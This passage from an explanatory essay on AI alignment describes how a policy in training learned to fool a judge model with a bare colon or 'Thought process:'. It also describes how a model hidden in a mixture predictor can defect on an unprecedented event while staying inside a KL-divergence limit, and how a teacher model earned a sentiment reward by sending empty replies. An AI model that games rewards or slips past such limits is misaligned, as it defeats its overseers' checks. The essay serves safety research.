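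In *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) report a more serious failure in language models that judge whether an answer matches a correct answer they are given. Many of these judges sometimes accepted an "answer" that was only a colon, or an empty opening such as "Thought process:". The researchers noticed this when a model they were training with such a judge stopped solving problems and produced only short openings of this kind. Adding examples of these openings to a judge's training data made it much harder to fool this way. The researchers could make this fix because a colon is obviously not an answer. It would be much harder to notice that an AI had learned to write grant proposals that exploited a weakness in a copy of Rosa.

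An imitation of a particular judge is likely to be worse than a model of what most people prefer, since the copies that Ahn and colleagues tested captured little of what distinguishes one person from another. Peng and colleagues' digital twins were more trusting than the people they imitated, which could make such twins too lenient when judging applications.

### Keeping an optimiser close to an imitator

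If searching for high ratings is dangerous, the builders could limit the search. One method is to sample many actions from an imitation of Rosa and choose at random from the 1% with the highest ratings. This makes no action more than 100 times as likely as it was under the imitation. If the imitation would cause a particular disaster once in a million decisions, the new system would cause it at most once in 10,000.

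Developers of language models usually do something similar by penalising the system's KL divergence from a base model that predicts human text. Cohen and colleagues examine this method in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*. The method would work well if the system had to stay close to the trusted person's actual behaviour. In practice the system has to stay close to a prediction of that behaviour, and a predictor gives some probability to strange behaviour it can't rule out.

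Suppose the predictor is a weighted mixture of possible models of Rosa. One is correct. Another predicts that she will behave normally until something unprecedented happens, such as an offer of a billion pounds, and then do whatever earns the most reward. Both fit all her files equally well, so the evidence never lowers the second model's weight relative to the first. Let w be the second model's weight when the offer arrives.

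The mixture gives any sequence of actions at least w times the probability that the second model gives it. If the system behaves as the second model predicts, its total KL divergence from the mixture is therefore at most ln(1/w), however many actions it takes. If w is one in a million, the total is at most 13.8. But if the real Rosa would have taken each of the system's next 100 actions with a probability of one in 1,000, and the system takes them with certainty, its divergence from her is 100 × ln 1,000, or about 691. A limit of 20 would have prevented this behaviour if the builders had measured divergence from Rosa, but allows it when they measure divergence from the mixture.

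More data about Rosa's old job would not solve this. A smaller limit on the average divergence per decision would not solve it either, unless the limit was extremely small, because a total divergence of 13.8 spread over 10,000 decisions is only about 0.0014 per decision.

Cohen and colleagues looked for signs of the problem in a real language model. The model played a teacher in a written conversation with the base model, which played the student. The teacher earned a reward when a classifier judged the student's replies to be positive in tone, and its training limited how far it could depart from the base model. The teacher learned to send empty replies much of the time, rather than to encourage the student. A first empty reply is unlikely under the base model, but after several of them more become likely, so staying silent soon adds very little to the measured departure.

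The experiment didn't involve anything dangerous, and Cohen and colleagues say that today's systems are too weak to show exactly the failure described in their theory. But the experiment shows that a system can stay fairly close to a model of human conversation, as measured by KL divergence, while doing something that hardly any human teacher would do.

They propose instead keeping the system close to their cautious imitator, which asks for help when its models of a person disagree. The correct model of Rosa would then be enough to block actions she would never take, even if other models predicted them, but nobody can run the full version.
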